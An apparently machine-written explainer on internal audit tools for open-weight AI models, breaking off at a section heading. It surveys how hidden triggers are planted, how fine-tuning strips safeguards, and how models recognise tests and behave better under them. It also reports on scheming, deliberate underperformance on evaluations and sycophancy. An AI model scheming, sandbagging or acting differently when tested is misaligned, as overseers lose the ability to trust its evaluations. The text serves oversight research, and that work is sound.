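# Shared internal audit tools for open-weight AI models: feasibility, accuracy and role in governance

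## Open-weight models and what an auditor can examine

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The weights are the fixed numbers that training produces, and they determine what the model computes. Well-known open-weight language models include Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and DeepSeek's models. Claude and GPT are closed. Their developers keep the weights, and customers send text to the developers' servers and get text back.

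In a third-party audit, someone other than the developer or the customer examines a model against stated questions or criteria. Auditors of a closed model get only the access the developer grants, whereas auditors of an open-weight model can download it and study its weights without permission. They still need tools to do this, and researchers have mostly built such tools for one model at a time. A shared tool that a regulator or a company could apply to any new release would save a lot of repeated effort, if someone can build one that works.

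### How a model turns text into activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. A layer takes the current vector for a token, together with the vectors for earlier tokens, computes an update and adds it:

vector after layer 12 = vector after layer 11 + update from layer 12

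The weights determine how each layer computes its update. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one of those tokens, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. "Activations" is the wider term for all the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, both in the residual stream and inside the layers. An auditor can study the weights without running the model, because they are the same for every text. Activations change with the text, so the auditor has to choose a text and run the model on it to get them. If only one odd phrase switches a behaviour on, the activations for texts without that phrase may show little trace of the behaviour.

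Many internal tools (tools that read or change a model's weights or activations) work on the residual stream at a single layer. For example, *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) uses the vector at the last token of a passage, taken from a layer halfway through the model. In OLMo-2-7B, a model from the American nonprofit Ai2, that vector contains 4,096 numbers. Other models use vectors of other lengths, and even when two models use the same length, the 200th number in one is generally unrelated to the 200th number in the other. These differences cause much of the difficulty of building a shared tool.

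### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means training a model further on new data. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again for any purpose.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 16 trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096). Together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than one percent as many as W. The model then computes with W + BA in place of W. People can share the LoRA as a small separate file, or add BA into W and publish the sum. If they publish the sum, nothing in the file marks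 the change as an addition.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo the safeguards that current fine-tuning methods add. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that users can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and that standard evaluations often miss the damage.

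### What a release contains

A typical release has the weight files, a configuration file with the number and size of the layers, the tokenizer that splits the text, and a licence. It usually also has a technical report or a "model card", a short description of the model and its test results. The training data is usually missing. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code, such as Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between, since the company publishes much of the data but not all of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of sixteen notable open releases includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

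The documentation released with model weights contains little about safety. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the documentation for the most popular 2025 release from each of ten organisations with heavily downloaded models. Six organisations mentioned screening training data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI, for its gpt-oss models, reported testing what happens when someone fine-tunes the model to do harm. None mentioned training the model to resist such tampering, releasing it in stages, or any method for tracing copies afterwards. Casper and colleagues note that a missing mention doesn't prove that a developer skipped the work, but most auditors start as outsiders and can't tell whether it was skipped or just not reported.

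The weights are also only one component of most products. A company that offers a model through an app often adds filters that block harmful requests and answers. Anyone who runs the downloaded model can leave these filters out, so an audit of the weights describes the model without them.

### Three kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into types, partly using terms from software testing.

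With black-box access, the auditor sends chosen inputs to the system and studies the outputs. White-box access, which internal tools need, lets the auditor fine-tune the model and examine its weights, activations and gradients (numbers that show how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly). Some forms of access fall between these, such as a service that returns the probability of each next token but nothing deeper. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer made and deployed the system, including training data, source code, records and internal test results, as well as help from the developer's technical staff.

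Open weights give an auditor full black-box and white-box access, along with a permanent copy of the model. The developer therefore can't see which tests the auditor runs or change the model between the test and the report. A second auditor can repeat the work on an identical file.

Open weights give an auditor no outside-the-box access beyond what the developer chooses to publish. Weights alone will therefore seldom show whether the developer's own tests found a problem before release, or whether a slanted answer comes from a deliberate instruction or a careless choice of data. An auditor may establish that a model has a behaviour without being able to tell how the model acquired it.

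### Three meanings of "universal"

People who propose a universal audit tool can mean quite different things by it.

An audit tool is universal in the weakest sense when only its method carries over from one model to another. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and people then label those features. Researchers can train one for almost any language model, but one trained for Llama won't work on Qwen. Kim and colleagues describe rebuilding the tools for each new model as normal.

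In a stronger sense, a shared tool is a single reader with a small part trained for each model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), for example, uses one language model, a small version of Qwen, to describe in words the activations of other models, including a Llama and a Gemma. An adapter converts their vectors into a form the Qwen model can use. Kim and colleagues built a similar system. They connect several models to one common space and then freeze it. To add a new model, someone trains a pair of simple converters for it on ordinary text. They restrict this to compatible models because some models fail to align.

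In the strongest sense, a shared tool works on a new model the day it comes out, with no training. Black-box tests more or less do this already, since the same questions can be put to any chatbot. An internal tool would have to handle vectors of a new length and layout, which is much harder.

For a regulator, the choice between these senses is partly a matter of money and delay. Under the weakest sense, every important release requires a new research project. Under the middle one, someone has to train a small converter and then check that the readings obtained through it are reliable, and the checking could easily be more work than the training.

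### What an audit may ask

Five questions come up repeatedly:

- Does the model have a behaviour that someone planted in it, or that it hides when asked?
- Is there a hidden trigger (also called a backdoor), an input that switches on behaviour the model otherwise doesn't show?
- Is the model politically biased?
- Can it do something dangerous, such as writing working cyberattacks?
- How well does it resist misuse, including attempts to strip out its safeguards?

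Internal tools have the most to offer on the first two. A black-box test can't record a behaviour that the model doesn't show during testing. Hidden triggers are the extreme case. If the trigger is a random string of five tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 candidates, and an auditor who tried a million every second would need about 300 billion years to test them all. Real triggers are probably less random than that, and good guesses help, but trying inputs one by one is not a general solution. The change to the weights can also be tiny. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant a trigger in a capable model by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside the layers. Microsoft also found, however, that advanced AI agents can spot the anomalous edits.

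Auditors can assess dangerous capability mostly by testing a model's behaviour. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Obtaining a result like that doesn't require access to activations. Auditors still need the weights, because a model that refuses a dangerous task may do it after a little fine-tuning. For this reason the UK AI Security Institute wants auditors to fine-tune an open model adversarially and then measure the worst it can do. That requires white-box access, but not interpretation of the model's internals. The exception would be a model that deliberately performs badly on the test, because auditors would then have to detect hidden behaviour.

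Auditors test resistance to misuse the same way, by attacking the safeguards, through fine-tuning among other means, and examining the model's outputs. Resistance is currently low. According to the 2026 survey by Casper and colleagues, even for models that withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Political bias is the issue that least requires access to a model's internals. An auditor can start by asking the model about elections or border disputes in several languages and comparing the answers. Internals might then help to explain a slant, or to catch a model that answers differently when the question looks like a test. Shared internal tools therefore have a narrower use than the word "audit" suggests, mainly to examine what a model's answers don't reveal.

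### Who would use the result

Regulators have to decide whether to restrict a model, demand more information about it or warn the public, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their survey. Unless the developer hands a model over before release, regulators can audit it only after copies have spread, though the audit can still affect who uses them.

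Researchers decide whether a finding is solid enough to publish and what to look at next. A false lead wastes some of their time, but they can usually run another experiment.

Deployers, the companies and individuals who build on the model, have to decide whether to run a particular file, which often comes from someone other than the original developer. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with "abliterated" in the name. The word means that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have been downloaded millions of times. If the uploader added a hidden trigger during the same edit, a deployer would have no obvious way to know. Deployers do have the advantage that they can pick a different model on suspicion alone.

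### The gap between open and closed models in late 2026

All of this is more pressing because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each of the best open-weight models on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures leave out models that the closed companies have built but not released, so open-weight models are probably further behind the true frontier.

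Other measures show similar but somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the lag in cybersecurity is six to seven months, with the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scoring 160 in October against 171 for the closed leaders. They caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

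Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, handles only a fraction of the world's AI traffic, so its ranking is a rough guide. A regulator in Europe or the United States may find a foreign developer's training data, records and staff very hard to reach, and may have only the downloaded weights to examine.

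## The main views on shared internal audit tools

Few people in this debate object to outsiders examining open-weight models, but they disagree about what an auditor should look at first and whether better tools are what audits most lack. Some researchers want to build and share tools for examining a model's internals. Others would start with ordinary tests of behaviour and examine the internals only when those tests fail. Some evaluators say auditors need to know what happened during training, as well as having the complete weights. Several scholars of auditing think the tools matter less than who appoints the auditor and what happens as a result of the report.

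### Build internal tools and share them

The argument for shared tools runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone can study public weights without the developer's permission.
2. Prompts can't reveal a behaviour that they don't trigger.
3. A model may recognise a test and behave well for as long as it lasts.
4. A tool that answers questions in plain language lowers the skill an auditor needs.
5. When auditors use the same instrument, other people can compare their results.

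One view is that researchers should build one shared set of tools for reading model internals and let regulators, academics and deployers all use it. Different people have contributed parts of the argument for this view.

The argument about access comes mainly from a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues. An auditor who can only prompt a model can't try every input and must guess which ones matter, and those guesses affect the results. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain an answer is of limited use, because the explanation tends not to match how the model reached the answer.

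Casper and colleagues add that prompting can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of prompts can show that one doesn't. Their example is a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor who can only prompt it may find no difference between its answers to conservatives and liberals, but the next pair of answers could still differ. An auditor with access to activations can train a classifier, a small program that uses them to try to tell which kind of user the chatbot is talking to. If no classifier can do it, the chatbot probably isn't registering the difference and so can't act on it. Casper and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than transcripts that show no pandering, though they call such methods imperfect. In its summary of the paper, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and took part in the work, said it is better to understand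 why a model behaves well than only to see that it does.

Access to the weights also makes attacks stronger. An auditor can use gradients to steer an input towards a failure instead of searching more or less blindly. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. An auditor can also alter the activations directly, which sometimes exposes failures that are hard to reach through text. Casper and colleagues conclude that the more scrutiny an audit needs, the more access the auditor should have, and that every audit should disclose what access the auditor had. They wrote mostly with closed models in mind, and they discuss at some length how to give auditors access without leaking the weights, for example by having them work in secure rooms at the developer's offices. Audits of open-weight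 models don't need these precautions because the weights are already public.

Models can behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%, but largely because the model had become much better at spotting tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. Anthropic's researchers then found a direction in the activations associated with recognising tests. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. In a May 2026 post, Apollo Research argued that because models can recognise tests, evaluators of dangerous models now need white-box access to do their job properly.

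In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model, which they call an activation oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. They point out in a summary for general readers that existing tools require deep expertise and custom work for each new question, whereas a practitioner can simply ask an oracle what a model's hidden goal is. Training one took 10 hours on a single high-end chip for a small Qwen model and 90 hours for a Llama model about nine times larger. The same oracle also works on fine-tuned copies of its base model, so everyone who audits a variant of Llama could in principle share one. The developers acknowledge that an oracle does not show the mechanism behind its answers, that it often guesses wrong, and that it will usually answer anyway because they did not train it to express doubt.

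Two auditors with private tools can't easily tell whether their reports differ because of the models or because of the tools. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed professional AI auditors, several of whom wanted open tools and data that others could inspect. The paper recommends that funders and policymakers favour open-source audit tools, partly so that others can repeat an audit and check its result.

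### Test behaviour first

*The Evaluation Differential*, a 2026 paper on models that act differently under test, bases audits on behaviour because safety claims are about behaviour, which is what harms people. It uses a model's statements about being tested, and the information encoded in its activations, only to help interpret how the model acts. The paper's second reason is that outsiders can nearly always observe behaviour but usually need a developer's cooperation to see activations. Only the first reason applies when the weights are public.

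A journalist whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed had reached much the same position from experience. The journalist said that inside access can be a trap because it gives such a limited view, while the outputs are what affect people. A commenter on the essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* also doubts that evidence from internals alone would ever convince others that a model is deceptive. A regulator who wants to restrict a popular model on such evidence would face that difficulty.

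The next premise is that prompting takes few resources and has a good record. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) points out that researchers found some of the most important facts about language models by studying only inputs and outputs. For example, models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that requires "B is A". The paper also suggests that if humans met an intelligent alien species, playing card games with them would teach us things that dissection wouldn't. An older forum essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues more bluntly that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better with other methods.

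Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a milder version of this view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team now recommends "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest method first and adding complexity only when it fails. Its list of simple methods includes prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, but also two light techniques that use activations, so the rule discourages complexity more than the use of model internals. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

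A fair comparison with behavioural testing also has to show that the internal tool added something. *Pando* (2026) describes a common flaw in such comparisons, the "elicitation confounder". If an auditor could have got the hidden information by asking the model, finding it with an internal tool doesn't show that the tool was needed. *Pando* therefore limits the number of queries and scores a tool by how much it improves predictions of the model's behaviour beyond what prompting achieves. Defenders of behavioural testing can also point to *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with planted behaviours on which tools that automate prompting did best overall.

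Behavioural testing can also go beyond a list of questions. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggests having a second model read the target's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, editing that reasoning so that the target appears to have concluded it isn't being tested, and asking many copies the same question to see whether their answers agree. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can do all of this, since they control every token it reads. On this view, auditors should exhaust these methods first, and an internal tool is worth using if it finds problems the other methods miss.

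### Examine the training as well as the weights

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) calls for auditors to study how a model developed during training. It focuses on scheming, which it defines as an AI covertly pursuing goals its developers don't want while concealing its intentions or abilities from them. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, but outside testers usually get only the last one or something close to it. A scheming model can pass tests at that point only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it does nothing flagrant when anyone could notice, and its reasoning is too opaque for anyone to work out how it would have acted in other circumstances. If either condition fails, testers can in principle catch it.

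Testing an earlier checkpoint might expose such a model. A tendency to game the training process could rise sharply halfway through training and then stop being visible, because the model has absorbed it or because later training has taught the model not to show it. A tester with only the final weights would miss that rise. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, but it considers this likely and thinks testing checkpoints would be worth starting even if the idea were only plausible.

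The proposal has three parts. Checkpoint evaluations test intermediate versions of the model and examine the reasoning those versions write out. Data inspections cover the examples and practice tasks used in training, along with logs of what the model did in them. These inspections could establish whether training repeatedly rewarded the model for scheming, which no test on a checkpoint can do. Process reviews cover the developer's own decisions. For example, a developer might notice alarming reasoning and respond by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but a developer who does it every time has in effect trained the model to write reasoning that looks fine. An auditor with all the data but no record of those decisions could still be falsely reassured.

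Apollo Research argues that outsiders should review training runs because developers study them mainly to fix product problems, and a model that hides its scheming well causes none. Even a conscientious developer can't prove its findings to the public without revealing trade secrets, whereas an outside reviewer could inspect the material and publish only the conclusion. The reviews could run alongside training, so they needn't delay a release. Apollo acknowledges that developers have little reason to open their records until evaluators have a proven method, which evaluators can't develop without the records. It suggests starting with old training runs, or with the short stretch between two checkpoints that behave very differently. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the outcome.

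There are reasons to give auditors training records even if models don't scheme. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that such records help auditors choose their tests and trace a fault to its source. For example, if the records show that a developer collected human ratings from an unrepresentative group, an auditor knows which biases to look for. They also cite reviews of widely used public datasets that found previously unnoticed hateful and child-abuse material. The 2026 survey by Casper and colleagues also ends with a call for openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

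For most open-weight models, this means the auditor must again ask the developer for permission, because only the developer can provide unpublished checkpoints and training logs. Apollo Research doesn't expect regulation to make training-run assessments compulsory in time, so it is relying on developers to volunteer.

### Fix the institutions around the audit

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, approached the subject from other industries. They compared thirteen audit schemes, covering such things as company accounts, organic food and nursing homes, and picked out five features on which the schemes differ:

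- how someone chooses what to audit, and against what standard
- how independent the auditor is
- what the auditor can get access to
- what training and rules of conduct auditors have
- what anyone must do once the audit is over

A company may choose and pay its own auditor, set the scope, decide what the auditor sees and then do little about the findings. An audit like that may be no different in practice from the company checking itself. Raji and colleagues conclude that audits alone are unlikely to hold anyone to account.

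Public weights solve much of the access problem and help auditors stay independent, since they no longer have to work for the developer to reach the model. But public weights don't provide funding for audits, oblige anyone to respond to them, or determine which question an auditor should ask. Raji and colleagues want auditors to ask narrow questions, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the US Fair Housing Act, rather than "Is there bias?". Someone has to decide what the provision forbids before a description of a model's activations can be used to answer such a question.

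Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. Well over a hundred of the tools measure or explain a system's performance, and even more help auditors set standards. Only two are for communicating results, and not many more are for campaigning on them. One practitioner said that people who design audits should plan the penalties for a bad result with as much care as the audit itself. The interviewees wanted better tools, and some doubted that popular methods of explaining a model were valid, but they also described a lack of funding, a fear of lawsuits and uncertainty about what regulators expected of them.

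The catalogue closed in September 2023, before activation oracles existed, and few of its tools deal with the internals of language models. The argument still applies, because a new way to measure models would add to an already crowded part of the catalogue without giving auditors more money or authority.

### How far the views are compatible

Many of these people hold more than one of these views. The 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues argues for both internal access and training records, and Apollo Research called for white-box access in May 2026 and for training-run assessments in July. Raji and colleagues stress institutions, but they also regard poor access to data and systems as the most serious weakness of AI auditing. *The Evaluation Differential* puts behaviour first but says a complete audit should use every kind of evidence the auditor can get. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably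 Find Deceptive AI* argues that neither internal nor behavioural methods will be highly reliable against a superintelligent system, and recommends using both because they are likely to miss different things.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to do first and what to fund. However, there is a tension between internal tools and training-run assessments, because Apollo's argument depends on the final model's reasoning being opaque. A tool that could reliably read that reasoning from the finished weights would greatly reduce the need to go back through the training. The case for training records gets stronger if internal tools stay unreliable, but auditors who can't obtain those records would then have only behavioural tests.

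### Where they part

An activation oracle works only for one base model and its fine-tuned variants, so auditors of a new model family can reuse the training method but must train a new oracle. The longer it takes to adapt an internal tool, the stronger the case for starting an audit with behavioural tests.

It is unclear how much internal tools find that prompting doesn't. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says the oracles are hard to evaluate, because one may reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and answer from that text alone, but that they can probably be improved substantially. Commenters on *AuditBench* disagree about whether its results are evidence against internal tools in general or mostly against the current ones. Companies also work much harder on a product's friendly manner than researchers do on a test model's. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably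 Find Deceptive AI* suggests that internals may therefore be a better guide than outputs in real products, even where they aren't in the laboratory.

Views differ on how much a clean audit result shows. Casper and colleagues hope that understanding a model's internals well enough could provide evidence that a problem is absent. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* questions how anyone would know they hadn't missed the problem, and whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough. Apollo's position implies that a model could still be scheming even if an audit of its final checkpoint finds nothing.

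**Validation.** Researchers can score a tool against behaviours they planted, since they know the right answer. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their test models are simplified, because each differs from its base model in only a few ways, while ordinary training changes many things at once. *Pando* proposes that every internal tool should have to beat prompting at predicting behaviour. That standard may be hard to apply when the tool is meant to find behaviour that prompts never trigger.

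**Institutions.** Raji and colleagues want to settle first who appoints auditors and what must follow from their reports. Apollo would rather start with voluntary pilots because it doubts the rules will arrive in time. With open weights, outsiders can also publish whatever they find and leave deployers to respond, but people disagree about whether this can work without legal authority.

**False assurance.** Supporters of internal tools can argue that an imperfect signal is better than none, provided that the report states its limits. Critics of audits worry about "audit washing", in which a company uses an audit to make bad practice look respectable. Readable internal evidence can also mislead by sounding relevant when it isn't. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) tests for this by measuring whether audit reports written by language models rely on internal evidence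 from a different case.

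## How the tools read a model's internals

An auditor using internal tools can either run the target model on a text and interpret its activations, or work directly from its weights. Older tools return tokens or features that a person has to interpret. Most newer ones return sentences, because researchers have trained a language model to do the interpreting. Sentences are easier to use but harder to trace back to particular activations or weights.

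### The logit lens and sparse autoencoders

The logit lens shows roughly what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. An auditor takes the vector from, say, layer 20 of a 32-layer model, skips the remaining layers and converts the vector straight into token probabilities. Repeating this at every layer shows how the prediction develops. The logit lens needs no training and adds almost no computation beyond running the model. But it reduces thousands of numbers to a ranking of single tokens, so it is better at finding a secret word than a plan.

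A sparse autoencoder represents the same vector with learned features, often tens of thousands of them. Its encoder gives each feature a score and, in a common design, sets all but the highest few scores to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector by multiplying each remaining feature's direction by its score and adding the results. Researchers train the encoder and decoder together to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original. Training requires a lot of ordinary text and access to the activations, but no labels.

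After training, a feature is only a numbered direction with no label. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) used an automated procedure to work out what each feature stands for. It collects the passages on which a feature is most active, and a language model writes a label for them. Another model then uses only the label to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. The procedure rates the label by how closely these predictions match the feature's actual activity.

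A sparse autoencoder fits a single layer of a single model, so Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* provides a separate one for each Llama. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic limitation, which is that the logit lens and sparse autoencoders both express a model's activations as a weighted sum of items from a fixed list. A sparse autoencoder can't report a concept it has no feature for, and such gaps are hard to predict.

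### Activation oracles

An activation oracle lets the auditor ask a question instead of looking through a list. One of the targets that Karvonen and colleagues used was a version of Google's Gemma fine-tuned to play a word game, in which it gives hints about a secret word and never states it. To look for the word, an auditor would:

1. Run the target on a short text, such as a demand to reveal the word, and save the vector at one or more tokens from a layer about halfway through.
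2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer's number, a row of placeholders (one question mark for each saved vector) and a question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?"
3. Run the oracle on that prompt and, just after its second layer, add each saved vector to the oracle's own vector at the matching placeholder.
4. Read the oracle's answer.

The addition in step 3 follows this formula:

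h' = h + |h| · v/|v|

Here h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, v is the saved vector, and |h| and |v| are their lengths. Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by |h| makes it as long as h. If h had length 10 and v were (3, 4), which has length 5, the code would add (6, 8) to h. Without this rescaling, a very long v could outweigh h, and a very short v could have little effect. Because of the rescaling, the oracle receives no information about v's original length.

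Earlier work had replaced h with v. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the vectors at the placeholders grew as much as 100,000-fold during training, so they added v to h instead.

The oracle is a copy of the target's base model plus a rank-64 LoRA. The training code switches the LoRA off to produce activations and on to answer questions about them, so one set of weights can do both.

Karvonen and colleagues trained on about one million examples, or 65 million tokens, of three kinds:

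- **Context prediction (600,000 examples).** The oracle receives one or more vectors from a passage and has to produce the tokens that came just before or just after. Half of the passages come from web pages and half from chats. Nobody has to label anything, so researchers can make as many of these examples as they like.
- **Classification (336,000 examples).** These are yes-or-no questions built from seven existing datasets, on matters such as whether a film review is positive, whether a statement is true or which tense a sentence uses.
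- **Questions about system prompts (64,000 examples).** A system prompt is a standing instruction to a chatbot, for example to talk like a pirate. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and answers questions such as what tone the assistant is using.

Many of the examples supply only a single vector, because an oracle that gets a vector for every token can often reconstruct the text and answer from that, without learning to interpret anything beyond the text. The vectors come from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model's layers, so the same oracle can work at several depths.

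The oracle is trained only on activations from the original model, which has no hidden behaviour added. When an auditor uses the oracle on a copy fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour, the method relies on a general skill carrying over to a task the oracle was not trained on.

Training took 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for Qwen3-8B and 12 hours for Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.3-70B took 90 chip-hours on the newer H200, spread over four chips, so training finished in less than a day. After training, answering a question takes about as much computing as any other short exchange with a model of that size.

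An oracle can also compare two versions of a model. The auditor runs both on the same prompt, subtracts the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gives the oracle the difference. Karvonen and colleagues used a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then asked the oracle to describe what was happening in the text. Because both models receive the same prompt, the subtraction removes most of the information about the joke, so the answer should reflect what fine-tuning changed. For one of the models, the oracle's description pointed to risky financial advice. Unlike a direct question about one model's activations, this comparison requires access to the original model.

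### Predictive concept decoders

An oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activation it came from. A predictive concept decoder is meant to fix this by putting a short list of features, which Huang and colleagues call concepts, between the activation and the answer. They built theirs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An encoder scores 32,768 concepts at each token and keeps the top 16. A decoder, a copy of the same Llama with a LoRA, receives only those concepts and the question. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pick concepts that would be useful for many different questions.

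Training has two stages. In the first, the code cuts web text into passages of 48 tokens and divides each into three equal parts. The target processes the first two parts, the encoder compresses the activations from the middle part, and the decoder learns to predict the last part. The system thus learns to keep whatever helps predict the text that follows, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild the current activation. In the second stage, Huang and colleagues freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the target infers about its user, such as the user's job or marital status.

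The researchers tried training on between 18 and 144 million tokens and chose 72 million, because the concepts became little easier to interpret beyond about 100 million. Nearly a third of the concepts stopped being used in a run of that length, until the researchers added a term to the loss that encourages unused concepts to become active again.

This lets an auditor check the decoder's answer against a small number of labelled concepts. For example, when the target refused a harmful request, it usually cited the user's safety, while the decoder cited legal liability. The active concepts did include some with labels related to liability. Huang and colleagues treat this as a lead worth investigating and call such applications speculative.

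### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers need questions whose answers they already know to train an oracle, and an auditor using one has to think of the right question. A natural language autoencoder has neither requirement. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that the intermediate description is ordinary text.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the system as three copies of one language model. The target stays frozen and supplies activations. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and must reproduce the original activation. It needs only the layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a final step that turns its last vector into the reconstructed activation.

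Let h be an activation, z the verbaliser's description of it and R(z) the reconstructor's output. Training tries to minimise the reconstruction loss:

L = average of |h − R(z)|²

The average runs over many activations and descriptions. Every activation is first rescaled to length 1. To make the loss easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

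FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − m|²)

Here m is the mean of all the activations. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced m would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always producing m gave an average error of 0.80 and the autoencoder's average error were 0.24, the autoencoder would explain 1 − 0.24/0.80, or 70%, of the variance.

The reconstructor can learn in the usual way, by adjusting its weights to reduce the error, but the verbaliser can't. Its output consists of separate words, and a word can't be changed very slightly to see whether the error falls. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbaliser for attempts that work. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor turns each into a vector, and the reward is higher when the error is lower. Training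 then makes the better descriptions in the group more probable. *Exploring Generalization in NLAs*, a small replication on Qwen2.5-7B, used four descriptions per activation.

The loss does not require the text z to make sense to a person, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could end up using a private code. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the variance explained went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this mainly with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points, and Claude Opus 4.5 writes a summary of what a language model would probably be tracking at the cut. One passage, about a political purge in Korea in 1519, breaks off in the middle of the words "Annals of the Joseon". Claude's summary mentions the style of a historical chronicle and the need to finish the dynasty's name. The team trains the verbaliser to produce such summaries from the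 activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

The warm start alone explains about 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%, while a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. To check whether the verbaliser was using a private code, the team paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. However, the writing gets worse as training goes on. The team also acknowledges that the warm start introduces unknown biases, because it teaches the verbaliser Claude's guesses about what a model would be tracking.

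The verbaliser could also copy out the text that the activation came from instead of describing the activation. It sometimes quotes this text, but it can't copy all of it because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training passages are longer than that.

### One activation through the loop

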